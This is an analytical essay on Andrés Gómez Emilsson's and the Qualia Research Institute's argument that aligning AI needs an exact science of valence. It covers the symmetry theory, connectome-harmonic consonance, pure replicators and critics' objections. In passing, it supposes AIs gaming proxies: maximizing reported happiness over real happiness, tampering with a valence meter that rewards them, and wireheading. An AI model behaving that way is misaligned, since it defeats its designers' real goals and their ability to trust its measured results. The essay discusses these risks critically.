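# Andrés Gómez Emilsson's case that aligning AI requires a science of valence

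## The argument and the ideas it depends on

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a San Francisco nonprofit that studies consciousness, says in its FAQ that without a precise way to quantify how actions affect conscious experience, nobody can guarantee that an AI system will act benevolently. This claim condenses an argument that QRI's co-founder Andrés Gómez Emilsson has developed since 2015. He argues, roughly, that if what ultimately matters is how good or bad experiences feel, then a machine powerful enough to reshape the world needs an accurate account of which things feel and how, and that no such account exists yet.

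Gómez Emilsson holds a master's degree in computational psychology from Stanford and began writing about consciousness on his blog, Qualia Computing, in 2015. According to a history that the Qualia Research Institute (QRI) published with its 2021 strategy, he incorporated the institute in December 2018 with Romeo Stevens and Mike Johnson, who had been writing independently on the same questions. *QRI's FAQ* is a joint product, so some sentences in it may not express Gómez Emilsson's own view. He posted it on his blog with thanks to Johnson and two other colleagues.

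### Terms

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the tartness of lime, two examples from the glossary of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI). QRI uses the word in this broad sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers who deny that qualia exist have a narrower sense in mind, in which qualia are nonphysical, impossible to put into words, and known without any chance of error by the person who has them.

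Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one having it. Drinking hot chocolate under a blanket after coming in from the cold has positive valence, stubbing a toe has negative valence, and most experiences contain some of both. Valence realism is the view that there is a fact about how good or bad an experience feels, whatever the person reports or prefers. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2019), Gómez Emilsson imagined rating his own state at seven out of ten when it was really five. He thinks people judge changes in valence better than its level, so someone who eats a piece of chocolate can usually tell that they feel better than before.

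Qualia formalism is the further hypothesis that each experience corresponds exactly to a mathematical object with the same structure. A well-made colour chart is a rough analogy, since the distance between two patches matches how different they look. Formalists expect an exact map of this kind for the whole of an experience, including how pleasant it is. QRI takes the idea from integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, but does not accept his particular mathematics. Johnson's symmetry theory of valence is a guess at which property of the mathematical object corresponds to pleasantness.

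Functionalism is the view that what a system computes or does determines whether it feels anything and what it feels, regardless of what it is made of. An abacus adds the same way whether its beads are wood or metal. Functionalists think the same is true of experience, so the right processing would feel the same done with buckets of water as it does in a brain. Johnson said in 2019 that many AI researchers lean towards this view. QRI rejects it, arguing that there is no objective fact about which computation a physical system is running.

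The value-loading problem is how to get an AI to adopt intended values as its own final goals. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, illustrated the difficulty with a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Programmers can usually write down only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing they care about. Smiles are a proxy for happiness, but a machine could maximize smiles by freezing people's facial muscles.

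If the programmer instead had an exact measure of pleasure and gave the AI no other goal, the AI might produce hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from given resources. Most of the energy in a good meal goes to keeping the diner alive, and very little goes to the enjoyment. Hedonium would use all its energy for enjoyment, and it would not contain a person in the ordinary sense.

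### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the FAQ's one sentence runs as follows.

1. Value lies in experience.
2. Valence is a real and exact property of experiences.
3. A powerful optimizer pursues the goal its designers specified, even where they meant something else.
4. Only a physical theory can determine which systems feel, and how good or bad their experiences are.
5. So designers cannot safely specify the goal of a powerful optimizer without such a theory.

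The premise about value is ethical, the one about optimizers concerns engineering, and the other two are claims about what consciousness is. QRI treats the claims about consciousness as empirical and hopes to test theories built on them, although much of the current case for these claims is philosophical.

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) calls the ethical premise sentientism and states it in a strong form: value and disvalue lie *entirely* in conscious experience. Gómez Emilsson supports something like it with the case of a student who believes she wants her degree. If she were given a drug on graduation day that blocked the action of her brain's opioids, he said in the 2019 interview, the day would feel meaningless to her, so she must have been after the pleasure all along. He offered this as an intuition and did not report testing it. Even if he is right about the drug, the case concerns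 what motivates people rather than what they have reason to do. A parent may find the hours at a sick child's bedside joyless and still have excellent reason to be there.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists some who tie it to the capacity for consciousness of any kind, and others who base it on desires or agency that might exist without consciousness. Johnson told the Future of Life Institute that one can accept that valence is real without accepting that anyone ought to maximize it, though he does think it is very important ethically. The argument probably doesn't require sentientism, because even if suffering is only one of the things that matter, the goals of an AI that cannot recognize it would still be incomplete.

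Gómez Emilsson argues that valence is real by citing feelings for which there was no specific selection pressure. The screech of a Bay Area commuter train lies outside the range of the human voice and resembles nothing in our ancestral past, yet people find it awful. He concludes that valence depends on the pattern of an experience and need not depend on goals or utility functions. The example is suggestive, but a general aversion to harsh noise would also explain it, and neither explanation implies that valence is *exact*. Johnson's answer is to wait for results. People once doubted that lightning, static and magnets had a common structure, and the success of a compact theory settled the question. Formalism would likewise gain strong support if a few equations predicted how people feel better than a sprawling functional description does.

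In criticizing utilitarian ethics, the Qualia Research Institute (QRI) observes that most formulations do not distinguish a state that combines extreme pleasure with extreme suffering from a completely neutral one, such as white noise. Any measure of valence that gives a single number has the same problem, because both states could score zero even though few people would be indifferent between them. An AI would therefore need a measure with several parts and a rule for weighing them, and that rule seems to be an ethical one.

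The engineering premise is more dated than the others. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, objected to it soon after Bostrom's book appeared, in a response reproduced in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 20*. Davis argued that an AI able to manipulate people must already understand what they consider moral, and that it is hard to see a technical obstacle to making it follow that morality. He proposed instructing it to do nothing that a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. Readers replied that the machine might tamper with the records, and that the dead never considered most of the questions a transhuman civilization would face.

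Later events have supported Davis on one point. Developers in 2026 do not define happiness in code. Their language models learn the word from vast amounts of text, and the developers then shape the models' behaviour with examples and written principles. The models often interpret a user's meaning correctly, though they do not reliably act on it. This greatly weakens the 2014 version of the problem, but it weakens Gómez Emilsson's version less. What people say about happiness is mostly about people. It does not settle whether an insect feels anything, let alone a data centre, so models that learn the word from it also learn that uncertainty.

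The argument therefore relies heavily on the premise that only a physical theory will do. This premise combines two claims: that designers need a correct theory of which systems feel, and that the correct theory will be about physics. Many scientists reject the second. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, groups several leading theories under computational functionalism, the hypothesis that running a certain kind of algorithm is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and reports no consensus on which theory is right. Berg, in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, offers a functional account of valence, on which the goodness or badness of an experience is identical to the error signal that indicates whether a learner is moving toward its goal or away from it. Valence would then be real and possibly exact, and engineers could look for it in the algorithm without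 asking what the hardware is made of. Gómez Emilsson would resist this, since he holds that pleasure can occur without learning or reinforcement and that valence does not require an agent. But if Berg were right, the argument would still hold without the word "physical", because it depends on having a correct theory of valence, whether or not that theory is physical.

### Help, requirement and machines that suffer

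In its writings on AI, QRI variously claims that a science of valence would help alignment, that alignment requires one, and that people need one to avoid building machines that suffer. These claims need different evidence.

The Qualia Research Institute's claim that understanding valence would help with AI alignment is modest. In 2021 it listed seven benefits of understanding valence, starting with treatments for mental illness and chronic pain, and put progress on the value-loading problem sixth. It described that problem as which values to instill in an artificial general intelligence, which is slightly different from Bostrom's problem. One commenter in *Superintelligence 20* separated three tasks: working out what we want, writing it down formally, and causing an AI to be motivated by it. A finished science of valence would help with the first two tasks, but would not by itself cause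 an AI to be motivated by the result.

A philosopher commenting on the 2021 strategy objected to the timing of even the modest claim. The philosopher expected AI to cause upheaval within a few decades, and argued that if this goes badly, research on valence will have mattered little, and if it goes well, people can do the research afterwards with far better tools. Johnson replied that the order may matter, because the best futures might depend on understanding consciousness and human preferences before superintelligence passes certain thresholds. He did not show that they do. To support his reply, QRI has to show that people will make some early decision about AI that they cannot easily reverse and would make differently if they understood valence.

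The numbered argument concludes that alignment *requires* a science of valence, and the FAQ's word "guarantee" makes that claim easier to defend than it first appears. Engineers currently have no way to guarantee benevolence. The practical question is whether an AI could be acceptably safe without an exact measure of experience, and that depends on what one asks of the AI. VanRullen describes value alignment as making a system's objectives conform to a predefined set of ethical, moral or legal principles. Such a set can include a rule against killing people or resorting to blackmail without any theory of qualia. He also argues that the danger of human extinction grows with a system's intelligence, and that consciousness affects that danger only indirectly and could raise or lower it.

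If that is right, an AI could be safe, in the sense of leaving humanity alive and in charge, even if its designers didn't understand valence. Making it benevolent would be harder. Johnson made this point in 2019 with an image borrowed from Bostrom, saying that most safety research is meant to ensure that there is a Disneyland, and that somebody should also make sure there are children in it. The numbered argument is strongest for an AI that decides on its own what to fill the future with, and much weaker for one that does limited tasks under human supervision.

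The claim about suffering machines is independent of the preceding argument. A system might be in agony while doing exactly what its designers want, and a system that feels nothing could still kill people. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) treats unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI systems as two separate dangers. According to the FAQ, some physical systems that perform computations may have negative valence that no outside observer is aware of, and without a theory of what produces unpleasant experience, people could build superintelligences that suffer intensely while they solve important problems.

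The case for a theory of valence is hard to dispute when it comes to machines, because the usual evidence of pain is unreliable. People can say they are in pain, and a dog's yelp resembles our own cries enough to count as evidence, but a machine that learned to talk from human text would talk about pain whether or not it felt any. In an online discussion of research on digital minds, *The field is interested in looking more closely at valence*, one participant remarked that the difference between good and bad experience in alien minds is not trivial to state. Another answered that improving digital welfare would be very hard without an account of that difference. In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) supposes that an AI might have pleasure and pain. Drawing on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, Thomas sets up mathematical problems in which the quality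 of the AI's experience counts alongside its performance. Applying this to a real machine would require knowing how good or bad its experience is, which QRI wants to measure.

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) is officially agnostic about whether digital computers are conscious but considers it unlikely in their current form, which makes this concern less urgent. Its doubts come from the binding problem, the question of how separate physical events form one unified experience. QRI argues that present computers work through localized steps, so they may produce fragments of qualia but probably not a unified experience. The suffering machines in the FAQ are hypothetical ones that have somehow solved the binding problem. A functionalist has more reason to worry that computers already in use could suffer.

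In its FAQ, QRI also says it thinks that a very large part of the danger from powerful AI will come from developers and users who reason from loneliness, resentment, envy or anger, and that finding ways out of those states would make them more ethical. Johnson made the point more starkly in 2019, when he called nihilism an existential threat because people who feel that nothing matters have little reason to avoid risks. The FAQ does not estimate how much of the danger comes from such states, and programmers who are content can misspecify a goal just as easily. The remedy also does not depend on an exact theory of valence, since any treatment that relieved despair would work. Johnson also acknowledged that a technology for manipulating emotions directly might have worrying uses.

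The other point is that a good theory of consciousness could help people coordinate. QRI thinks the world is building AI without a clear, positive idea of what to do with it, and that without one the default objective becomes taking over the world. The theory could supply new Schelling points, which are options people settle on without negotiating, as two friends separated in a station might both head for the clock. For a theory of valence to do this, rival laboratories and governments would have to both find it convincing and want the future it describes. They could agree about which states feel best and still quarrel over who gets to have them.

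## 2015 to 2016: an exact measure of valence as a goal for AI

In September 2015 Mike Johnson published an essay on how understanding valence might make future AI safer. He wrote that research on valence could simplify the value-loading problem if pleasure is a core part of what people value or should value. With an exact definition of pleasure, designers would then know what to maximize and how to describe it to a machine. People who doubt that pleasure is so central could still use the definition to check an AI's plans before it carried them out. They could ask how a plan would affect the pattern that corresponds to pleasure, and treat a large loss as a warning.

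Some of Johnson's ten reasons concern minds that people might create. Early AI systems and brain emulations (computer copies of particular brains) may malfunction in ways that make them suffer, and a detector of suffering would let researchers halt them. An AI might also simulate people in detail to work out what they want, and the simulated people could suffer, a possibility that Bostrom calls mind crime. Designers who knew the exact pattern of suffering could more easily specify what the AI must not simulate.

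Johnson also distinguished happiness from a utility function, the ranking of outcomes that guides an agent's choices. An agent can get the outcomes its utility function ranks highest and feel nothing good, so he suggested using valence research to align the two. For emulations and machines modelled on brains, valence might supply a makeshift utility function. It might also help with wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of doing the work the signal is meant to reward. Evolution had to solve a similar problem in animals.

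His other reasons are less direct. He argued that drugs such as modafinil seem to improve thinking largely by making dull work more bearable, so a theory of valence might lead to stronger ones. He also suggested that clearer ideas about consciousness would help people coordinate and that happier people would take more care over their survival. QRI's founders later repeated versions of both ideas. Johnson already warned that misuse of the same knowledge could lead to totalitarianism.

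These are arguments that valence research would help. Johnson went further in *Principia Qualia*, a short book he published in November 2016. According to the summary in QRI's *PrincipiaQualia*, he called research on consciousness and valence "centrally necessary" for good answers in ethics and AI safety, though not sufficient. He objected that the safety research of the time tried to teach machines human values by having them observe human behavior. A machine trained this way can learn accidental patterns in its examples as if they were rules, and human values are themselves fuzzy and inconsistent. These are good reasons to want another source of information about value, but they don't show that the source has to be an equation for pleasure.

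### Deriving the symmetry theory

In the book, Johnson broke the problem of consciousness into eight smaller ones. One is to decide which physical processes contribute to consciousness, and another is to find where one mind ends and the next begins. Others are to choose the right scale of description, turn the relevant physical facts into a mathematical object, and match features of that object to features of the experience. He claimed that a theory of consciousness must solve all eight problems and that solving them might be enough. By his count, integrated information theory handles four or five. *A review of principia qualia* rejects Johnson's case for building a theory up from physics but accepts most of his account of what such a theory must do.

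Johnson began with valence because, as he told the Future of Life Institute, he considers it the easiest part of consciousness to reverse engineer. He assumed qualia formalism and valence realism, and also that the mathematical object representing an experience has a rich structure. If the object matches the experience exactly, any clean distinction in one has a counterpart in the other. He judged valence to be global (it belongs to the whole experience), simple, not made up of other feelings, and intuitively important. The corresponding mathematical property should share these features, and symmetry seemed to him to fit.

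This reasoning narrows the search but doesn't single out one property, because others, such as an object's overall size, are also global and simple. The judgment that valence is global is also open to dispute. The pleasure of a meal and the ache of a bad knee can seem to be present in the same experience, which suggests that valence is at least partly local.

Johnson offered further hints. Pleasure seems harder to produce in the brain than pain, which would make sense if pleasure needs more coordination. Music and abstract mathematics please people more than their usefulness for survival would predict, and both are full of pattern.

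In mathematics, a symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves the object unchanged. A square has eight: four rotations, counting the one that does nothing, and four reflections. A rectangle that isn't square has four. Johnson takes the number of symmetries as the standard measure of how symmetrical an object is, but a slight change to the object can greatly reduce that number. Moving one corner of a square slightly, for example, usually reduces it from eight to one. In a 2023 paper, Johnson acknowledged that nobody may be able to calculate the number for an object as complicated as a human mind in the foreseeable future. Compressibility is a more practical substitute, since a symmetrical object contains repetition and takes less information to describe.

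The choice of mathematical object is also a problem. QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents the theory as an exact law of nature that holds for every conscious system. It uses one function to turn brain data into a mathematical object and another to derive the properties of the experience from that object. QRI concedes that for any such pair of functions, infinitely many others give the same results using different objects. Those objects may differ in symmetry, so the theory is ill-defined without a reason to prefer one. QRI suggests preferring the object that takes the least processing to construct. It also considers plausible candidates unlikely to differ much in symmetry, but does not prove this.

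### From chords to brain waves

Johnson compares pleasant experiences to a major chord, unpleasant ones to nails on a chalkboard, and neutral ones to white noise. Acoustics makes it possible to put numbers on the comparison. Sethares (1994), in *Adaptive tunings for musical scales*, fitted a formula to volunteers' ratings of how dissonant two pure tones sounded together, a pure tone being a single frequency. For two tones with an amplitude of 1, where f is the lower frequency and Δ is the gap between them in hertz, the roughness is

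e^(−3.5sΔ) − e^(−5.75sΔ), with s = 0.24 / (0.021f + 19).

An A at 440 Hz played with the note a semitone above it, at 466 Hz, scores about 0.18, close to the formula's maximum. The same A with a tone at 660 Hz, a perfect fifth above, scores about 0.001. The scale is arbitrary, so the scores are useful only for comparison.

The simple 3:2 ratio of the fifth does not explain its smoothness when the tones are pure. If the upper tone rises from 660 to 670 Hz, which spoils the ratio, the roughness falls slightly further. Plomp (1962), in *Musical Consonance and Critical Bandwidth*, concluded that for pure tones consonance is not related to simple ratios. Ratios matter once the notes have overtones, as the notes of most instruments do. Suppose each note has two overtones, at twice and three times its basic frequency, all equally loud. The notes at 440 and 660 Hz then share a frequency, 1,320 Hz,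 and the total roughness between them is about 0.005. With the upper note at 670 Hz, its first overtone moves to 1,340 Hz and clashes with the one at 1,320 Hz, raising the total to about 0.15. Culture also affects judgments of consonance, as Eerola and Lahdelma (2021) note in *Register impacts perceptual consonance through roughness and sharpness*, so acoustics only partly explain consonance, even for chords.

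In *Quantifying Bliss*, a June 2017 talk, Gómez Emilsson proposed applying the same reasoning to brains. He drew on the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy, who treats the brain's network of connections as something that can resonate like a metal plate. The network has natural patterns of activity, called connectome harmonics, and Atasoy describes a brain scan as a mixture of them in different strengths. Gómez Emilsson's procedure first sets aside as noise any activity the harmonics cannot explain. It then takes the harmonics in pairs and adds up the dissonance between those close enough to clash. Whatever remains counts as consonance, and the more of it a brain has, the better the person should feel.

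Two tones clash when they fall within the ear's critical band, a range of frequencies that the ear cannot fully separate. Gómez Emilsson's procedure assumes that brain harmonics have a critical band of their own, but he offers no measurement of it. He also assumes that harmonics estimated from functional MRI capture what matters for consciousness, although functional MRI tracks blood oxygen and not the firing of neurons. A third assumption is that consonance among these harmonics tracks the symmetry of a mathematical object nobody has yet constructed. Moreover, each harmonic is a single pattern, so if harmonics behave like the pure tones in the calculation, which have no overtones, the procedure will give higher scores to harmonics that are far apart, and simple ratios between them will not raise the score. It would then measure an absence of clashes, which is not obviously the same as symmetry.

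If the proposal is right, consonance should rise with pleasure, dissonance with suffering, and noise with emotional flatness. The drug MDMA should produce strong consonance at high frequencies and little dissonance, while SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, should add noise. Gómez Emilsson published the written version, *Quantifying Bliss* (2017), before anyone had run the experiment, so that nobody could accuse him of fitting the predictions to the results.

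### Evidence and criticism

No study published by late 2026 appears to have tested these predictions directly, by scoring brain recordings for consonance and comparing the scores with how people felt. The nearest results concern parts of the theory. Atasoy reported at a conference in 2017 that pleasant states under LSD went with high-frequency harmonics. Gómez Emilsson said only afterwards that the symmetry theory could have predicted this, and the finding concerns individual harmonics, not the consonance between them.

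*Connectome harmonic decomposition of human brain dynamics reveals a landscape of consciousness* describes a pattern of harmonics that marks the loss of consciousness, whether from anaesthesia or brain injury, and the opposite pattern under ketamine or LSD. This makes it more plausible that harmonics carry information about consciousness, but it is little evidence about valence, because being awake is not the same as being happy. Gómez Emilsson has also cited brain wave recordings that showed smooth, repeating rhythms during jhana, a state of deep and often blissful absorption in Buddhist meditation. The rhythms fit the theory, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that an absorbed meditator is thinking about very little.

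Johnson had suggested more direct tests in *Principia Qualia*. Researchers could check whether recordings of pleasant states compress better than recordings of unpleasant ones. They could also send harmonious signals into the brain, or more cheaply into the vagus nerve, and ask whether the signals felt good.

In 2021 Abby Hoskin, a doctoral researcher in neuroscience, asked Johnson in an online discussion why nobody had run the simpler test of scanning people while they feel distressed or peaceful and checking whether the dissonance score changes. Hoskin also doubted the mechanism, because researchers had studied brain oscillations for about a century and, as far as Hoskin knew, had not connected asynchrony with suffering. Asynchrony can even be useful, because it helps the brain keep similar memories apart. Hoskin thought functional MRI was poorly suited to the question and recommended EEG,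 which records electrical activity through the scalp and costs far less.

Johnson replied that EEG cannot yet locate brain activity precisely enough. QRI had needed to rebuild Atasoy's software, which was not open source, and still had to check its scoring algorithm on recorded sound before applying it to brains confidently. It was gathering scans of people in jhana and on MDMA, partly because stable states are easier to measure with a slow scanner. Johnson conceded that he had no analysed data that directly supported the theory, and hoped to have something under review within six months. These are reasonable explanations for a delay, but they are hard to reconcile with his claim, in the introduction that had started the argument, that QRI already had "a full empirical theory of suffering".

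Gómez Emilsson joined the discussion with a sharper prediction. Stimulating the brain's pleasure centres normally feels good, and he thinks this is because it produces harmony across the brain. The stimulation should therefore stop feeling good if researchers blocked the harmony, and people should still feel good if researchers produced the harmony while suppressing the pleasure centres. Such a result would be hard to explain if pleasure were simply activity in those centres. He also said it took him about three years, and many meditative and other unusual experiences, to become convinced of the theory. One critic took him to be asking people to feel that the theory was true before they could understand it. Introspection is a fair source of hypotheses about consciousness, but someone who uses the theory to guide their own meditation is poorly placed to judge whether it is true.

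Johnson allowed that the theory might be false and still be useful, if the brain does organize itself by reducing dissonance. That would be a respectable result for neuroscience, but symmetry would then be another proxy for pleasure, and so a bad goal for an AI to maximize.

### Why a proxy is not enough

A proxy can closely track what it is meant to measure in ordinary conditions and fail once somebody starts to optimize it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Suppose an AI has to choose between two policies for a city. Policy A improves people's lives, raising both true and reported happiness by 2 points. Policy B teaches people to give cheerful answers, raising reported happiness by 5 points and leaving true happiness unchanged. An AI that maximizes reported happiness will pick B, and the city will miss the 2-point gain in true happiness. A more capable AI makes this worse, because a search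 through a million policies will turn up more ways to raise only the reports than a search through ten.

An exact measure of valence would rank A first. But to build one, researchers need to know how people in a scanner feel, and at present they find out mainly by asking. If volunteers tend to overrate how they feel, a meter fitted to their answers will have the same error. A constant error would do little harm because it would leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but an error that varies could change it. For example, if a certain drug makes people exaggerate how good they feel, the meter will score that drug too high.

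A commenter on *Principia Qualia* raised a version of this problem with Johnson. In Johnson's view, what people feel depends on the brain's physical state, while what they report depends on the computations the brain performs, so their reports can fail to match their feelings. The commenter objected that experiments cannot test what the theory implies about such cases, since the experimenter has only the reports as evidence. Johnson answered that the physical state shapes the brain's model of itself, which in turn shapes what people say. He expects reports to be fairly accurate where accuracy helped our ancestors, but admits that there could be substantial blind spots elsewhere.

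A good theory can sometimes correct the evidence it started from. People judged heat by touch before thermometers showed that a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. They trusted thermometers over touch because the readings agreed with many other physical effects. A valence meter would need similar support, which the symmetry theory does not yet have.

Even an accurate valence meter could fail as a target for AI. An AI rewarded for a high reading might interfere with the instrument. If designers built the theory itself into the AI's goal, the AI would look for whatever scores highest, which might be nothing like the brains on which researchers had tested the theory. Johnson noticed a similar difficulty in 2016. If something like integrated information theory is right, a perfectly symmetrical system lacks the complexity that consciousness requires, so an AI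 that maximized symmetry might create something that felt almost nothing. His own measure of happiness therefore multiplies valence by the intensity of the experience and the amount of consciousness. This avoids the simplest form of the problem, but designers would then need exact theories of all three.

### Pleasure and everything else

In late 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an objection that would apply even if valence could be measured perfectly. Speaking personally, Taylor argued that most people would not want an AI that maximized pleasure and ignored every other human value, so they would do better to agree on a higher target. Designers would then need a way to give the AI those other values, such as having it defer to human moral philosophers on some questions. Any method that could do this should also work for pleasure,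 so there is little to gain from specifying pleasure in advance. Taylor was also doubtful about using valence to check an AI's plans, and compared it to asking for the closing price of the Dow Jones, which might reveal that something had gone wrong but can be manipulated.

Johnson replied that he was not proposing strictly hedonic values, and admitted that his 2015 essay had left this unclear. He agreed that humans should keep control of their moral future. But he insisted that the amount of horrific suffering in a possible world is a far better guide than a share index to whether we should want that world. He is surely right, but he called it a better *proxy*, which is much less than an exact specification of what an AI should aim for.

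His stronger argument was that an AI that faithfully deferred to moral philosophers would inherit their uncertainty. Some people claim, for example, that cows suffer more than humans because they have little intellect to blunt their feelings. Others claim that cows suffer less because they lack the self-reflection that language makes possible. Johnson found both arguments plausible and saw no good way to choose between them.

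Taylor's objection is therefore a good reason not to write pleasure into an AI by hand, but people still need to find out what feels pleasure and pain. That research can wait only if they could later revise what they had told the AI. Johnson worried that they might not be able to, because an AI built on its creators' mistaken ideas about consciousness could have difficulty updating those ideas.

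## 2016 to 2017: intelligences indifferent to experience

Johnson worried that people might give an AI the wrong goal. In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), Gómez Emilsson added the worry that competition could favour minds that don't care about experience, even if nobody sets out to build them. He defined a pure replicator as an intelligence that is indifferent to valence, its own and everyone else's, and that puts all its energy and resources into surviving and reproducing. It will accept continuous suffering if that helps it spread, and it has an advantage because it puts nothing into making the world better. Johnson repeated the definition in an online post introducing *Principia Qualia*.

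Pure replicators can be conscious, since the definition concerns what they care about. Gómez Emilsson thinks genes are probably pure replicators, while most animals are not, because they care a great deal about how they feel. He pointed to the economist Robin Hanson's scenario in which copies of human minds do nearly all the work. Employers there would cut every cost, so smiling would disappear if it used energy without raising output. He also thought people could become more like pure replicators, as with a colleague who takes modafinil to maximize income. In 2016 he suspected that human replicators of this kind would be harder to stop than AI ones.

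### Staying happy and competitive

Much of the 2016 essay is about how people could be happy all the time without losing this competition. Gómez Emilsson distinguished fast euphoria, such as the excitement of stimulants, from slow euphoria, such as the calm of opioids or a hug, and from spiritual euphoria, which comes with a changed view of the big picture. Someone who could switch on only one of these at will would risk getting stuck, as people on methamphetamine may when they repeat a single pleasant task for tens of hours. He proposed re-engineering the brain so that experiencing one kind of euphoria temporarily dulls it and makes another easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Leona and Link, work eagerly in the morning, explore strange creative states in the afternoon and relax blissfully at night.

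He had analysed how moods follow one another, using reports from hundreds of thousands of users of a social network, who chose their current mood from 176 words. Feeling "hopeful" or "relieved" often marked a shift from depressed moods to positive ones. But the reports covered ordinary moods, so they are weak evidence on whether anyone could cycle through euphoria for life.

Happy people would also need to earn a living. Gómez Emilsson hoped they could do so in a market for states of consciousness, where groups of researchers would discover valuable new states and sell instructions for reaching them. People already spend heavily on films, music and drink, so the demand exists. He acknowledged, though, that a society of pure replicators would have no use for such research. The market could therefore help to preserve concern for experience, but could not restore it in such a society.

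### The 2017 model

In *The Universal Plot* (2017), Gómez Emilsson presented the contest between consciousness and pure replicators as the central problem of ethics, and older ideas about good and evil as approximations of it. He called for a "Manhattan Project of Consciousness" to find states that make people happy, motivated and cooperative, and to protect a society built on them. He also described mathematically how a pure replicator chooses.

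An agent needs some system, perhaps a brain or a computer, to turn inputs into outputs. The model has these parts:

- e(o|i, s, c) is the efficiency with which system s produces output o from input i under physical constraints c, such as temperature and available materials.
- v(s|i) is the valence of the system when it receives that input.
- U(e, v) is the agent's utility, which may or may not depend on valence.

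If P(i) is the probability of each input, the agent chooses the system with the highest expected utility:

E[U] = Σ P(i) × U(e(o|i, s, c), v(s|i)), summed over the inputs i.

An altruistic agent's utility rises with positive valence and falls with negative valence, while a pure replicator's utility does not depend on valence. Gómez Emilsson noted that a fuller model would also account for how important each input is.

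Suppose two systems can do the same job. System A is slightly more efficient but suffers, while system B feels mildly good. The figures are invented, and each system's efficiency and valence are the same for every input.

| System | e | v | U = e | U = e + 0.5v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.05 |

The pure replicator picks A and the altruist picks B. Any weight on valence above about 0.07 is enough to change the choice from A to B. Rare inputs can matter too. If B's valence were 0.5 on nine inputs out of ten but −10 on the tenth, its average valence would be −0.55 and its score would fall to 0.525. The altruist would still choose B, but by a smaller margin.

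The model does not determine where the weight on valence should come from, which is an ethical matter. It also does not depend on any particular theory of consciousness, only on there being a fact about v, which the symmetry theory was meant to supply.

### Does caring cost anything?

Gómez Emilsson argued that, in the long run, competition pushes agents to ignore valence. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of pure replicators and altruists. The replicators always use the most efficient system and grow by 9% per generation, while the altruists sometimes accept a less efficient one and grow by 8%. The replicators outnumber the altruists by (1.09/1.08)^100, or about 2.5 to 1, after 100 generations and by about 10,000 to 1 after 1,000.

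The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the gap lasting. If it closed after 100 generations, altruists would still make up more than a quarter of the total. Gómez Emilsson wrote that the argument applies if altruism does not *reduce* reproductive fitness, though he seems to have meant *increase*. But altruists lose ground in this way only if altruism reduces fitness. If altruism made no difference to fitness, selection would not favour either side.

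There are reasons to doubt that the altruist's disadvantage would be large or permanent. Gómez Emilsson observed that happy people tend to be more motivated and productive. An altruist could also copy itself as fast as it can now and devote resources to wellbeing once there is nowhere left to expand. He listed among related writings an essay called *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder than Just Spreading*, whose title is close to an objection to his argument. But the delay would involve suffering if the altruist had to use systems like A, which suffer, during the race.

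Selection also requires agents whose goals differ. If every advanced AI started out caring about valence and copied its goals without error, there would be no indifferent lineage to take over. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about long competition among many agents with different goals than as a forecast of where all intelligence must end up.

Gómez Emilsson allowed for several exceptions. One is a singleton, a single agent in lasting control of the world, with no competitors to outgrow it. A good singleton would have to care about valence, so the outcome would depend on getting its goals right, a concern he returned to in 2026. Another is an environment that rewards altruism. He doubted that ordinary rewards would last, because a neighbouring environment without them might produce more efficient agents, who could invade and destroy whatever provided the rewards. He hoped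 to find environments where the reward is so basic that no stable rival could exist without it, but he did not describe one.

The remaining exception is that pleasant states might be the best way to perform some tasks. In Gómez Emilsson's best case, the most efficient systems always use pleasure, so even pure replicators fill the universe with bliss. In his worst case, the most efficient systems always use suffering. He considered a mixture much more likely and wanted researchers to find out which states work best for which tasks, so that society could encourage the right ones.

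Feeling may have a use. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) links feelings to intrinsic value mechanisms, which give a system a stake in what happens to it. On this account, language models lack these mechanisms because they do nothing between inputs and have no inherent drive that an input could disturb. A replicator that must sustain itself might well have such a drive, and so might feel. A universe without feeling would then be less likely, though the feelings in it would not necessarily be good.

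### Which computation is it?

To use the model, someone has to work out v(s|i), and Gómez Emilsson thinks this requires a physical description of the system. A functionalist would first find out which algorithm the system runs, then work out how that algorithm feels. He objects that the question "what algorithm is this system performing?" may have no definite answer, whereas a system's fundamental physical properties do not depend on who describes them.

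Johnson gives the example of a bag of popcorn in *Against Functionalism* (2017). When someone shakes the bag, there is some way to interpret the kernels' movements as the steps of a computation that simulates a person being tortured, and there are other interpretations that involve no torture. If suffering depends on which computation takes place, and nothing makes one interpretation correct, there seems to be no fact about whether anybody suffered. The Qualia Research Institute concludes that functionalists should stop believing in objective facts about suffering, though it grants that this would not make functionalism false.

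The popcorn example is not very convincing as it stands. In the online discussion of *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, one participant replied that the matching is only an interpretation and does nothing to move the kernels. A real program also determines what would have happened with a different input. The popcorn interpreter has to invent the matching after seeing where the kernels went, and that matching would be useless for the next shake. Thomas excludes such cases from his account of AI experience by requiring a fixed rule for translating physical states into computational states.

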